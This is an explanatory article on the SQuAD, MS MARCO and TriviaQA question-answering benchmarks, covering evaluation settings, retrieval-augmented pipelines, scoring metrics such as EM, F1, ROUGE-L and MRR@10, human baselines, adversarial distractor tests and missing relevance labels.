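# SQuAD, MS MARCO and TriviaQA: what three question-answering benchmarks measure and how their document lengths differ

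## Three ways to test question answering, and how answers are scored

Question answering is the task of giving a short, correct reply to a question in ordinary language. Researchers measure progress on it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Three English benchmarks from 2016 and 2017 remain in use. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that online workers wrote about single paragraphs of Wikipedia. *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues at Microsoft, 2016) pairs about a million Bing search queries with short web passages and, where the passages allow one, an answer written by a person. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) took about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts and then attached long documents from Wikipedia and the web.

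A percentage score on any of these datasets is hard to interpret without knowing what text the system could use. The same question can test reading, searching or memory, depending on what the system was given.

### One question, three tests

One SQuAD question asks: "How many provinces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" The reference answer is 32.

In reading comprehension, the tester supplies the question with a paragraph that contains the answer. Here the paragraph comes from the Wikipedia article on the Ottoman Empire and states that the empire "contained 32 provinces and numerous vassal states" at the start of the 17th century. The system needs no prior knowledge of the Ottomans, but it has to recognize that this sentence answers the question and pick out the number.

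In open-domain question answering, the system gets a question and must find the answer in a large collection of texts. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, tested SQuAD's questions this way, using 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles. In their system, a retriever picked five articles and a reader looked for the answer in them. Either part can cause a wrong answer, so this setting tests finding and reading together.

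In closed-book question answering, the system gets only the question. To say how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had, for example, a language model must rely on what it learned in training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares this to a closed-book exam, for which students must memorize the material, and compares open-domain question answering to an open-book exam. One of the paper's tests used TriviaQA's questions without its documents, so a "TriviaQA score" may come from a system that was given nothing to read except the questions.

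The gap between these settings is large. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public, on SQuAD questions whose answers appear in that text. A model with 2.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still answered only about 17% of them from memory, compared with 72% when given the original paragraph. *OKBench* (2025) and *CORTEX* (2026) allow the same comparison for other models. *OKBench* generates its questions automatically, and the "bridge" questions in *CORTEX* require linking two documents.

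| Model | Questions | Nothing supplied | Right text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, 2.2 billion parameters | SQuAD, in Gu and colleagues | 16.7% | 72.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | *OKBench* | 4.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | *OKBench* | 10.5% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | *OKBench* | 17.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | *OKBench* | 16.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | *CORTEX*, bridge questions | 47.2% | 96.1% |

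The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so scores are best compared within a row or among the four OKBench rows. Those four rows suggest that model size affects reading and recall differently. When given the passages, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters answers nearly as well as one with 27 billion, but it does much worse from memory.

Scores with search usually fall between those from the other two tests. In *CORTEX*, where models searched a pool of 6,000 documents, Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.0% on bridge questions when it could search repeatedly, 24.9 points higher than with a single search. But the same change lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 13.2 points.

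Models can also rank differently with and without a source text, so a closed-book ranking is a poor guide to which model answers best from a text. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in the closed-book setting, but above both when all three had the source page.

There is a further complication. A model that answers correctly with the paragraph in view may have known the answer anyway. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, handles this by running the same model on the same questions with no text, with the text under test, and with only the passages that hold the answer. The quantity of interest is then the share of the possible gain that the model achieved:

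share recovered = (score with the text under test − score with no text) / (score with only the right passages − score with no text)

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieved text and 0.70 with only the right passages, but one scores 0.10 with no text and the other 0.50. Retrieval gives the first system 0.50 of a possible 0.60 improvement, or 83%, and the second 0.10 of a possible 0.20, or 50%. The ratio is not useful when the right passages bring no improvement, and Xia marks such cases as invalid. It also describes averages, so it does not show what caused any single answer. To find the cause, a tester can remove or contradict the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*.

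### How a retrieval-augmented system works, and where it fails

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. 100 English words are usually about 130 tokens. A model's context window is the most text it can take as input at once, including the instructions, the question and any supplied documents. Tang and colleagues note that the evidence for a typical benchmark question is a sentence or two, which fits easily in a modern context window. Wikipedia as a whole is too long to fit, so a system that uses it to answer questions has to select which text to include.

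Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way of choosing what text to give a language model. A program retrieves text and adds it to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer. The simplest version has four steps.

The program first splits each document into chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens and lets neighboring chunks overlap a little. This is fast, but it can split a thought between two chunks. If one chunk ended with "At the beginning of the 17th century" and the next began with "the empire contained 32 provinces", neither would fully answer the Ottoman question.

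Next, the program indexes the chunks so that it can search them quickly. One kind of index records which words occur in which chunks. Another uses a neural network to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question, so if the collection is outdated or incomplete, later steps can't fix the problem without another source.

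The retriever scores the chunks against the question and returns the best few. BM25, a standard search formula, scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names and identifiers but poorly for paraphrase. For example, a question about "administrative divisions" may not match a chunk about "provinces". Embeddings handle paraphrase better and rare terms worse, so many systems combine the two. Some also rerank the results, using a slower, more thorough model to choose which chunks to keep. Reranking can also discard the right chunk, and *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) treats reranking errors as a separate category.

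Finally, the language model generates an answer from the question and the retrieved chunks. Even with the right chunk in its input, the model can give a wrong answer because it fails to use that chunk, uses an irrelevant one, or relies on its training instead. Gu and colleagues found that irrelevant documents lowered accuracy even on questions whose answers were in the model's training text, and that accuracy depended on both the number of irrelevant documents and the position of the useful one. Retrieving more text to make up for a weak retriever can therefore lower accuracy.

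A wrong final answer does not show which step failed. Builders may also fail to anticipate every problem. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) identifies seven failure points from case studies in research, education and biomedicine, and concludes that such a system can be validated only while it is operating. Newer "agentic" systems let the language model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. They can recover from a bad first query, but they can also stop too early.

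### How the scores work

Exact match (EM) is the strictest of the common scores. The scoring program converts the system's answer and the reference answer to lower case, removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and checks whether the two are identical. If a question has several reference answers, the system's answer needs to match only one.

EM = number of questions with an identical answer / number of questions

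Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Here "token" normally means a whole word, not the smaller pieces that language models use. The program ignores word order and counts the words that the two answers have in common:

precision = shared words / words in the system's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It keeps the best F1 over the reference answers for each question, then averages over all questions.

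Joshi and colleagues give an example from their analysis of a neural reader's mistakes. If the system answers "Napoleonic" and the reference is "Napoleonic Wars", EM is 0 because the strings differ. Precision is 1 because the answer's only word appears in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because the answer contains one of the reference's two words. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Of the 100 mistakes they examined, 12 were partly correct in this way.

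Extra words lower F1 as much as missing ones. "32 provinces" scored against the reference "32" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and again an F1 of 0.67, though most people would call the answer right.

Two scores labeled EM are not necessarily comparable. For their EM score, Gu and colleagues count an output as correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere. "The empire had 32 provinces" would pass their test but fail the one that Rajpurkar and colleagues defined.

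Both scores suit answers of a few words. MS MARCO's answers can be full sentences in the writer's own words, and *S-Net* (2017), an early system for that dataset, describes an official scoring tool that reports BLEU and ROUGE-L. BLEU measures how many short word sequences from the answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

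precision = LCS length / words in the system's answer

recall = LCS length / words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

The number β sets how heavily recall counts. When β is 1, the formula is the same as for F1.

Correct answers can get low ROUGE-L scores. For the query "tablespoon in cup", MS MARCO has the short answer "16" and a rewritten one, "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Scored against the full sentence, "16" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, so its ROUGE-L is 0.25 when β is 1. "A cup holds 16 tablespoons" is also correct but scores only 0.33, because the matching words come in a different order. Its token F1, which ignores order, is 0.60.

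Recall at k evaluates the retriever alone, before any model writes an answer:

recall at k = questions with a relevant text among the first k results / number of questions

This recall counts questions, whereas the recall inside F1 counts words. Chen and colleagues reported that the first five articles contained the answer text for 77.8% of SQuAD questions. Checking for the answer text takes little work, but a string like "32" turns up on many pages that have nothing to do with the Ottomans. When Gu and colleagues searched nanochat's training text for SQuAD answers, the answer string appeared in a retrieved document for 78.9% of the questions, but only 70.9% remained after a language model had checked the surrounding text.

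If a question needs two facts and the retriever finds only one, the formula above still counts a success. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) instead reports both the share of questions for which the retriever found every needed fact and the share of needed facts it found. Finding one of two facts would score 0 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

### True answers and faithful answers

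None of these scores measures whether the reference answer is true, or whether the system took its answer from the text supplied. The first is a question of factuality, which is whether what a model says is true of the world, and the second is a question of faithfulness, which is whether the text it was given supports what it says.

Suppose someone changes the Ottoman paragraph to say that the empire contained 23 provinces. A model that answers "23" is faithful to the document but wrong about the world, while one that answers "32" from memory is right but unfaithful. With the original paragraph, both models would answer "32" and get the same score on an ordinary reading comprehension test. Faithfulness doesn't apply in the closed-book setting because there is no document.

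A document can also become false without anyone altering it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites the claim that 19 European Union members use the euro as an example of a factual error, and gives 20 as the correct number. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, bringing the total to 21, so a model that faithfully repeats the correction would now be wrong too.

Papers use the term "factuality" differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors, much as above, while *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" for both and tests them separately. In its December 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on staying within a supplied document and 30.6% on recalling facts from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%, so which model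 is more "factual" depends on the test.

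## SQuAD: questions written about a single paragraph

SQuAD pairs each question with one paragraph, and the answer is always a span (an unbroken run of words) from that paragraph. SQuAD was designed to have a large number of questions written by people. Earlier reading comprehension datasets were either large or written by people, but not both. MCTest had 2,640 questions written by online workers, while a program produced the much larger CNN/Daily Mail set by blanking out names in news summaries.

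### Building the dataset

Rajpurkar and colleagues started with the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that had the highest PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the pages linking to an article. They picked 536 of these at random, removed images, figures and tables, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) report in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* that some shorter paragraphs remain because Rajpurkar's team adopted the length rule partway through. The average paragraph has about 120 tokens.

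Online workers in the United States and Canada then wrote the questions. A worker saw a paragraph, spent about four minutes writing up to five questions on it, and highlighted the answer to each one in the text. Workers earned $9 an hour. The instructions encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph.

Blocking copying probably reduced how much text SQuAD's questions share with their paragraphs. Efimov, Chertok and colleagues (2019), in *SberQuAD*, analyzed a Russian dataset that the bank Sberbank had built in the same way. The longest string of text that a question shared with its paragraph averaged 32.7 characters in the Russian data and 19.5 in SQuAD's training questions, although the two datasets had questions of similar length and paragraphs of similar length. The researchers suspect that the Russian workers copied and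 pasted more.

Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD by article, putting 80% of the articles in a training set, 10% in a public development set that builders use to check their systems, and 10% in a hidden test set. No test paragraph therefore comes from an article in the training set. Teams submit their programs, and Stanford runs them on the test questions.

Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each development and test question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. These answers serve as extra references for scoring and as the basis for the human score.

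Requiring a span makes answers easy to score, but it limits what a worker can ask. For example, a yes-or-no question usually has no answer to highlight. SQuAD answers average about three tokens. Dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of the answers, names 32.6% and common noun phrases 31.8%.

### How much reasoning the questions need

Rajpurkar and colleagues labeled 192 questions by hand, four from each article in the development set, to see what answering them required. Miller and colleagues later labeled another random sample of the same size using the same categories. A question can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

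| What the reader has to deal with | Rajpurkar and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Different wording that takes outside knowledge to match | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Different sentence structure | 64.1% | 62.5% |
| Information from several sentences | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Ambiguous question or disputed answer | 6.1% | 1.6% |

One question in the outside-knowledge category asks which governing bodies have veto power. The paragraph names the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, and the reader has to know that these are governing bodies. The several-sentences category includes questions that only require the reader to work out what "they" refers to in the next sentence.

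Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) got similar results from a third hand count, in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*. They looked for the fewest sentences needed to answer each of 50 development questions. One question had no answer in its paragraph. Of the other 49 questions, 45 needed one sentence, three needed two, and one needed three or more. SQuAD therefore mostly tests the ability to find and understand one sentence among about five.

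The first systems did poorly on SQuAD. Guessing at random scored 4.3 F1 on the test set, and a simple word-overlap method scored about 20. The best system in the original paper was a logistic regression model that used features such as matching words and grammatical links between question and sentence. It reached 51.0 F1, compared with 86.8 for people. It chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was picking the exact words within the sentence. Its F1 also fell as the structures of the question and the answer sentence differed more, while human F1 stayed steady.

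### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

In SQuAD 1.0 and 1.1, every question is supposed to have an answer in its paragraph. A system can therefore return the span that looks most related to the question without checking whether the text supports that answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tried to prevent this with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer.

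Online workers also wrote the unanswerable questions. They saw each paragraph with its existing questions and wrote up to five new ones that looked similar. Each new question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a careless reader might give the name of the 1940 law. Other workers swapped a name or date, used an antonym, or added a "never".

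The correct response to such a question is to abstain. Abstaining earns 1 point and any other response earns 0, for both EM and F1. Answerable questions keep the usual scoring, and abstaining on one of them earns nothing:

SQuAD 2.0 F1 = (sum of F1 on answerable questions + number of correct abstentions) / number of all questions

The SQuAD 2.0 test set has 8,862 questions, of which 4,332 are unanswerable. A program that always abstains therefore scores 48.9, and one that never abstains can score at most 51.1. This means a program can score close to 50 on SQuAD 2.0 without reading anything, whereas the best system in the original SQuAD paper only just reached 50 on version 1.0.

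The researchers tested systems that estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability passed a threshold tuned on the development set. The best system scored 66.3 F1, although the same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answers the workers had marked. Unanswerable questions from automatic methods were much easier to detect, and the best development score was at least 15.4 points higher with them than with the workers' questions.

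The new questions also contain errors. In a hand check of 100 "unanswerable" questions, 7 had answers. If that rate holds for the whole test set, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points for answering such questions.

### How systems passed the human score

Progress was fast on both versions. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, reports that the best F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, 25 months later. On SQuAD 2.0, the best score passed that version's human score in 10 months, from May 2018 to March 2019.

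The dates when systems passed human scores depend on the metric and on small margins. By March 2018, QANet, a system from Google and Carnegie Mellon, had passed the human EM of 82.3 on Stanford's SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard, but its F1 was still about two points below the human score. The system that passed people on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019 scored 89.474 F1, against 89.452 for people. The highest scores on a May 2024 copy of the leaderboard are 95.7 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.2 on SQuAD 2.0, both from 2021.

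The human score is a weak standard, however. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second answer workers had given to each question, treated it as the human prediction, and scored it against the remaining answers. So the human score for each question comes from one worker, who was answering one question every 24 seconds. The AI Index wrongly describes a group of people answering multiple-choice questions.

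This puts people at a disadvantage in several ways. An answer needs to match only one reference, and the human answer has one fewer to match than a system's answer does. Systems also learn from more than 87,000 training questions how much text a SQuAD answer usually includes. Workers got no feedback on how much to include, and the original paper attributes most mismatches to extra or missing words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

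Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that claims of superhuman reading lack support. They point to the arbitrary choice of one worker and the low pay, and note that dataset papers often leave out how many people took part and who they were. They think nobody has compared people and models under fair conditions, but they do not conclude that people are better.

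Better measurement raises the human score. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took the majority answer of three workers. In Miller and colleagues' study, the graduate student and postdoc coauthors practiced on 500 training questions, checked their answers against the references, and then answered about 1,000 development questions.

| Questions | Source of the human answer | Human F1 |
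|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.0 test set | One worker | 86.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 test set | One worker | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 development set, sample | Majority of three workers | 92.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 development set, sample | Researchers after practice | 95.1 |

The rise from 86.8 to 91.2 is puzzling, since the method was the same. Rajpurkar (2017) gives the higher figure in a blog post, *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, without explaining the change. The best system's lead on SQuAD 1.1 shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.6 when measured against the practiced researchers, but that comparison mixes development and test questions and relies on at most four people.

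The human score for SQuAD 2.0 is more reliable because its creators collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer. They also wrote that the earlier method had probably underestimated human performance.

### Whether high scores meant reading

A system can score well by understanding the paragraph, or by finding a sentence that resembles the question and taking a phrase of the right type from it. To tell these apart, Jia and Liang added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but was about something else.

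Their main method has four steps. Given the question of which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, a program first changes key words, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". Next it picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park". It then combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five workers correct the grammar, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer. The researchers try every remaining version on the system and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

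Average F1 across 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The distractor was clearly the cause. When one of the four systems the researchers studied most closely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop comes from the scoring method, which keeps the worst result over several versions of a paragraph and so counts ordinary slips more often. A fairer comparison uses one random distractor for both people and systems. In that test, human F1 fell by 3.4 points, while the 16 systems lost about 29 on average.

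Training on distractors helped less than it first seemed to. Jia and Liang retrained one system, BiDAF, on paragraphs with added distractor sentences, and its F1 on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained system's F1 was only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

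Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested whether a system could use a cruder shortcut and ignore the question or the paragraph altogether. They ran QANet on two altered versions of SQuAD. In one, each paragraph was paired with a random question. In the other, the questions were intact, but each paragraph was replaced with random words that had the candidate answers scattered among them.

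| What QANet received | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and paragraph | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Paragraph only | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| Question only | 0.6 | 4.0 |

SQuAD did well in this experiment compared with other datasets of the time. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial stories, a system that saw only the passage got more than half the answers right. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed. The question-only result is weaker evidence of this, since a system can hardly locate a span in random words. The paragraph-only result is more informative, because it means that a system can seldom tell from the text what a worker will ask about. The experiment could not detect whether systems match words between question and paragraph, because that requires both.

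Min and colleagues came closer to that problem by shortening the text. They trained and tested a strong system, DCN+, on full paragraphs and then on only the sentence that contained the answer. It scored 83.1 F1 with the paragraph and 85.1 with the sentence, so the rest of the paragraph slightly hurt its performance overall. They also found that a word-matching formula similar to BM25 ranked the right sentence first for 81.2% of questions, and a trained selector did so for 91.2%.

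Together, these experiments suggest that systems of that period used both the question and the text, but relied heavily on finding a sentence that resembled the question. This usually works on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs because few other sentences resemble the question, but Jia and Liang's distractors added one that did.

### What happened on new test questions

The leaderboard was also open to doubt because teams had compared their systems on the same hidden questions for years and had built on whatever scored well. This can raise scores without improving performance on new questions, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

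Miller and colleagues checked for it by repeating the original procedure. They sampled 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000, used their text from around June 2016, and hired workers under nearly the same instructions for the same inflation-adjusted pay. They also built three test sets from other sources: *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's, so the main difference was the kind of writing. They ran more than 100 leaderboard systems on all four new sets.

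| New test set | Questions | Average drop in F1, systems | Drop in F1, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Scores barely changed on new Wikipedia questions, and systems that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. This is good evidence that the leaderboard measured real progress at answering SQuAD-style questions about Wikipedia rather than adaptive overfitting.

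The systems did much worse on other kinds of text. XLNet, the best system tested, matched the researchers at 95.1 F1 on the original questions, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 while they scored 92.1. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new questions had different types of answers or needed more reasoning, and found that neither explained the drop.

Miller and colleagues' findings are compatible with Jia and Liang's. New Wikipedia questions have the same regularities as the old ones, so a system that relies on resemblance will do equally well on both. The ranking of systems held up fairly well even on text from Reddit and Amazon, which makes SQuAD more trustworthy for ranking systems than for measuring how well they read in general. All of these systems date from before 2021 and most were trained specifically for SQuAD, so the results are not estimates of what current language models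 can do.

### SQuAD in 2025 and 2026

Competition on the leaderboard has faded. The newest entries on the May 2024 copy date from September 2023. They test adapters, small add-on modules that developers train instead of the whole model. Their F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0 range from 80.3 to 87.0, below the human score. As of March 2025, the leaderboard's code had not changed since October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects.

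SQuAD still appears in comparisons of smaller models. ODESIA, a leaderboard at the Spanish university UNED, lists Qwen2.5-7B at 82.4 F1 and Llama-3.1-8B at 82.0, both below the much smaller RoBERTa-large at 87.2. This gap does not show that the newer models are worse at reading comprehension, because RoBERTa systems normally select a span while Qwen and Llama write their answers, and F1 penalizes extra words. ODESIA's scores are also lower than those on Stanford's leaderboard, where a single BERT model reached 91.8 on SQuAD 1.1 in 2018, so the two leaderboards are not comparable.

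Researchers also use SQuAD as data for other experiments. In 2026, for example, Gu and colleagues used it to compare what nanochat models remember with what they can read. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD years ago, but that matters little in such experiments because the researchers are interested in the difference between conditions.

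## MS MARCO: real search queries and short web passages

People looking for information typed MS MARCO's questions into Microsoft's search engine Bing or spoke them to its assistant Cortana. Microsoft then looked for text that might answer them. SQuAD's workers, by contrast, wrote questions about a paragraph they had read, so they already knew the answers.

### Building the dataset

MS MARCO had 100,000 questions when it was first released in December 2016 and 1,010,916 in version 2.1, released in April 2018. Bajaj and colleagues sampled queries from Bing's logs and used a classifier to remove those that did not ask for a specific answer. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) write in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* that the aim was to keep the 10–20% of English queries that a short passage could probably answer. That ruled out "youtube" (the user wants a website), "beef wellington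 recipe" (the answer is too long) and "buy xbox live" (the user wants to buy something).

For each question, Bing retrieved web pages and automatically picked about ten short passages from them. A crowd worker, called an editor, read the passages, wrote an answer based only on them, and marked the ones the answer drew on. This took 2.5 minutes on average. For about 35% of the questions, the editor found no answer in the passages and said so. These questions stayed in the dataset, and one of the original tasks was to recognize them. They are unanswerable because the search failed to find an answer, whereas workers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to mislead systems.

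A second editor reviewed some of the answers and rewrote those that had poor grammar, copied too much from a passage, or made no sense without the question. The dataset includes 182,669 of these "well-formed" answers, which a smart speaker could read aloud.

Fifty-three percent of the questions ask for a description, 26% for a number, 9% for a thing or organization, 6% for a place and 6% for a person. Many are not proper sentences because people type searches like "barack obama age".

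One MS MARCO query is "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". OSAP is a student aid program in Ontario. One of the passages Bing found says that Canadian citizens, permanent residents and protected persons can apply. The passage contains the necessary information, but no phrase in it answers the question, because the answer depends on the newcomer's legal status. An editor has to write something like "Yes, if you are a permanent resident or a protected person."

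### Scoring written answers

Exact match is of little use for such answers. "Only permanent residents and protected persons qualify" answers the OSAP question just as well as the answer above, but its exact-match score against that answer is 0. MS MARCO therefore uses ROUGE-L and BLEU.

Correct answers can score low, so a system's score means little without a human score for comparison. For version 2.1, Bajaj and colleagues had their five best editors each answer 1,427 questions again, and for each question they kept the answer with the highest ROUGE-L against the reference. Keeping the best of five answers favors people, whereas SQuAD's original method put them at a disadvantage. Even so, the human score was only 0.737 on the main task and 0.630 on well-formed answers.

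The leaderboard on Microsoft's MS MARCO website lists different figures for the main task. BiDAF, the baseline system, picks a span from a passage, as it does for SQuAD.

| ROUGE-L on version 2.1 | Question answering | Well-formed answers |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, in Bajaj and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| BiDAF, on the leaderboard | 0.240 | 0.169 |
| Best system on the leaderboard | 0.540 | 0.498 |
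| People, on the leaderboard | 0.539 | 0.632 |
| People, in Bajaj and colleagues | 0.737 | 0.630 |

Neither source explains the difference, but unanswerable questions probably account for much of it. Bajaj and colleagues included these questions, and BiDAF scores zero on them because it cannot abstain. If the leaderboard left them out, its score of 0.240 would correspond to about 0.240 × 0.65 = 0.156 over all questions, which is close to 0.150.

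On the main task, an Alibaba system beat the leaderboard's human ROUGE-L score by 0.001 in June 2019. A Baidu system had beaten the human score on BLEU-1, which counts single shared words, in November 2018, with 0.543 against 0.485. No system came close to the human ROUGE-L score on the task that required well-formed answers. Microsoft closed both leaderboards in October 2020, saying that neither task had seen large gains in the past year and that researchers were more interested in search.

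### From answering questions to ranking passages

Microsoft created the search task in October 2018 by combining the passages from all of the questions into one collection of 8.8 million. Systems must rank these passages for each query. A passage counts as relevant if an editor marked it as a source for the answer, which provides labels for more than 500,000 training queries. A second task uses 3.2 million full web pages and treats a page as relevant if a marked passage came from it.

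MS MARCO gave search researchers outside large companies more training data than they had ever had, just as they began to use pretrained language models. In January 2019, Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho submitted a ranking system based on one such model, BERT, and the top score jumped. *MS MARCO: Benchmarking Ranking Models in the Large-Data Regime* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the first known use of such a model for ranking. Systems based on BERT soon dominated the leaderboard.

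Most queries have only one marked passage. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, counted 6,980 queries in the development set, of which 94% had a single marked passage and none had more than four. The leaderboard therefore scores how near the top a system places that passage:

reciprocal rank = 1 / position of the first marked passage

If no marked passage is among the first ten results, the query scores 0. The official score, MRR@10, is the mean over all queries. For example, if a system ranks the marked passage first for one of three queries, fourth for another and outside the top ten for the third, its MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

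The top positions matter most. Moving the marked passage from second place to first adds 0.5 to a query's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01. *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2021) defends this weighting as a plausible model of a searcher who wants one good result and quickly loses interest further down the list.

The first official baseline, which used search methods from the 1990s, scored 0.167 in November 2018. A system would get the same score by placing the marked passage sixth every time. By September 2020 the best score was 0.439, from a system called RocketQA.

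### Good passages that nobody marked

Reciprocal rank counts every unmarked passage as wrong. But for each question, the editors saw only about ten of the millions of passages, and they did not have to mark every good one. Bajaj and colleagues warned that the collection probably contained unmarked answers.

For the query "what are the steps to a waltz dance", the marked passage gives only the leader's steps and refers to a missing diagram. One of the systems that Arabzadeh and colleagues tested ranked first a different passage that explains the box step, on which the waltz is based. A worker who compared the two preferred the box-step passage. A system that ranks that passage first and the marked one second scores 0.5, but it would score 1 if it put the marked passage first, despite the worker's preference.

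*RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes how this problem affects training. Developers usually train a retriever by giving it a query with one passage to rank high and several to rank low. The most useful passages to rank low are "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't. When the researchers read the unmarked passages that their retriever had ranked near the top, they found that 70% were relevant. Almost all of the 8.8 million passages are irrelevant to any given query, so this figure applies only to the top of a good retriever's list, but that is where hard negatives come from. Training with unfiltered hard negatives gave an MRR@10 of 0.260, compared with 0.324 when the negatives were passages for other queries. The researchers therefore used a second model to filter out hard negatives that were probably relevant.

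To measure how the missing marks affected the leaderboard, Arabzadeh and colleagues ran the system then in 30th place on all 6,980 development queries. Its first result differed from the marked passage for 5,112 of them. Crowd workers compared the two passages side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the system's passage as the better answer 58.6% of the time. People would therefore prefer this system's results more often than those of a system that always returned the marked passage, even though the latter would get a perfect score of 1.

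The workers' choices were noisy. In the other 1,868 cases, the system ranked the marked passage first, and workers who compared it with the system's second choice preferred the marked passage only 65.7% of the time. But random errors pull such percentages toward 50%, so they are more likely to hide a preference than to create one.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected the first results of several leading systems for 500 queries, added the marked passages, and had workers compare every pair. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new target. They then scored 16 systems against both sets of labels, including these:

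| System's place on the leaderboard | MRR@10, original labels | MRR@10, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.401 | 0.507 |
| 4th | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| 5th | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| 30th | 0.354 | 0.546 |
| 86th | 0.278 | 0.467 |
| 115th | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Imaginary system that always puts the marked passage first | 1.000 | 0.332 |

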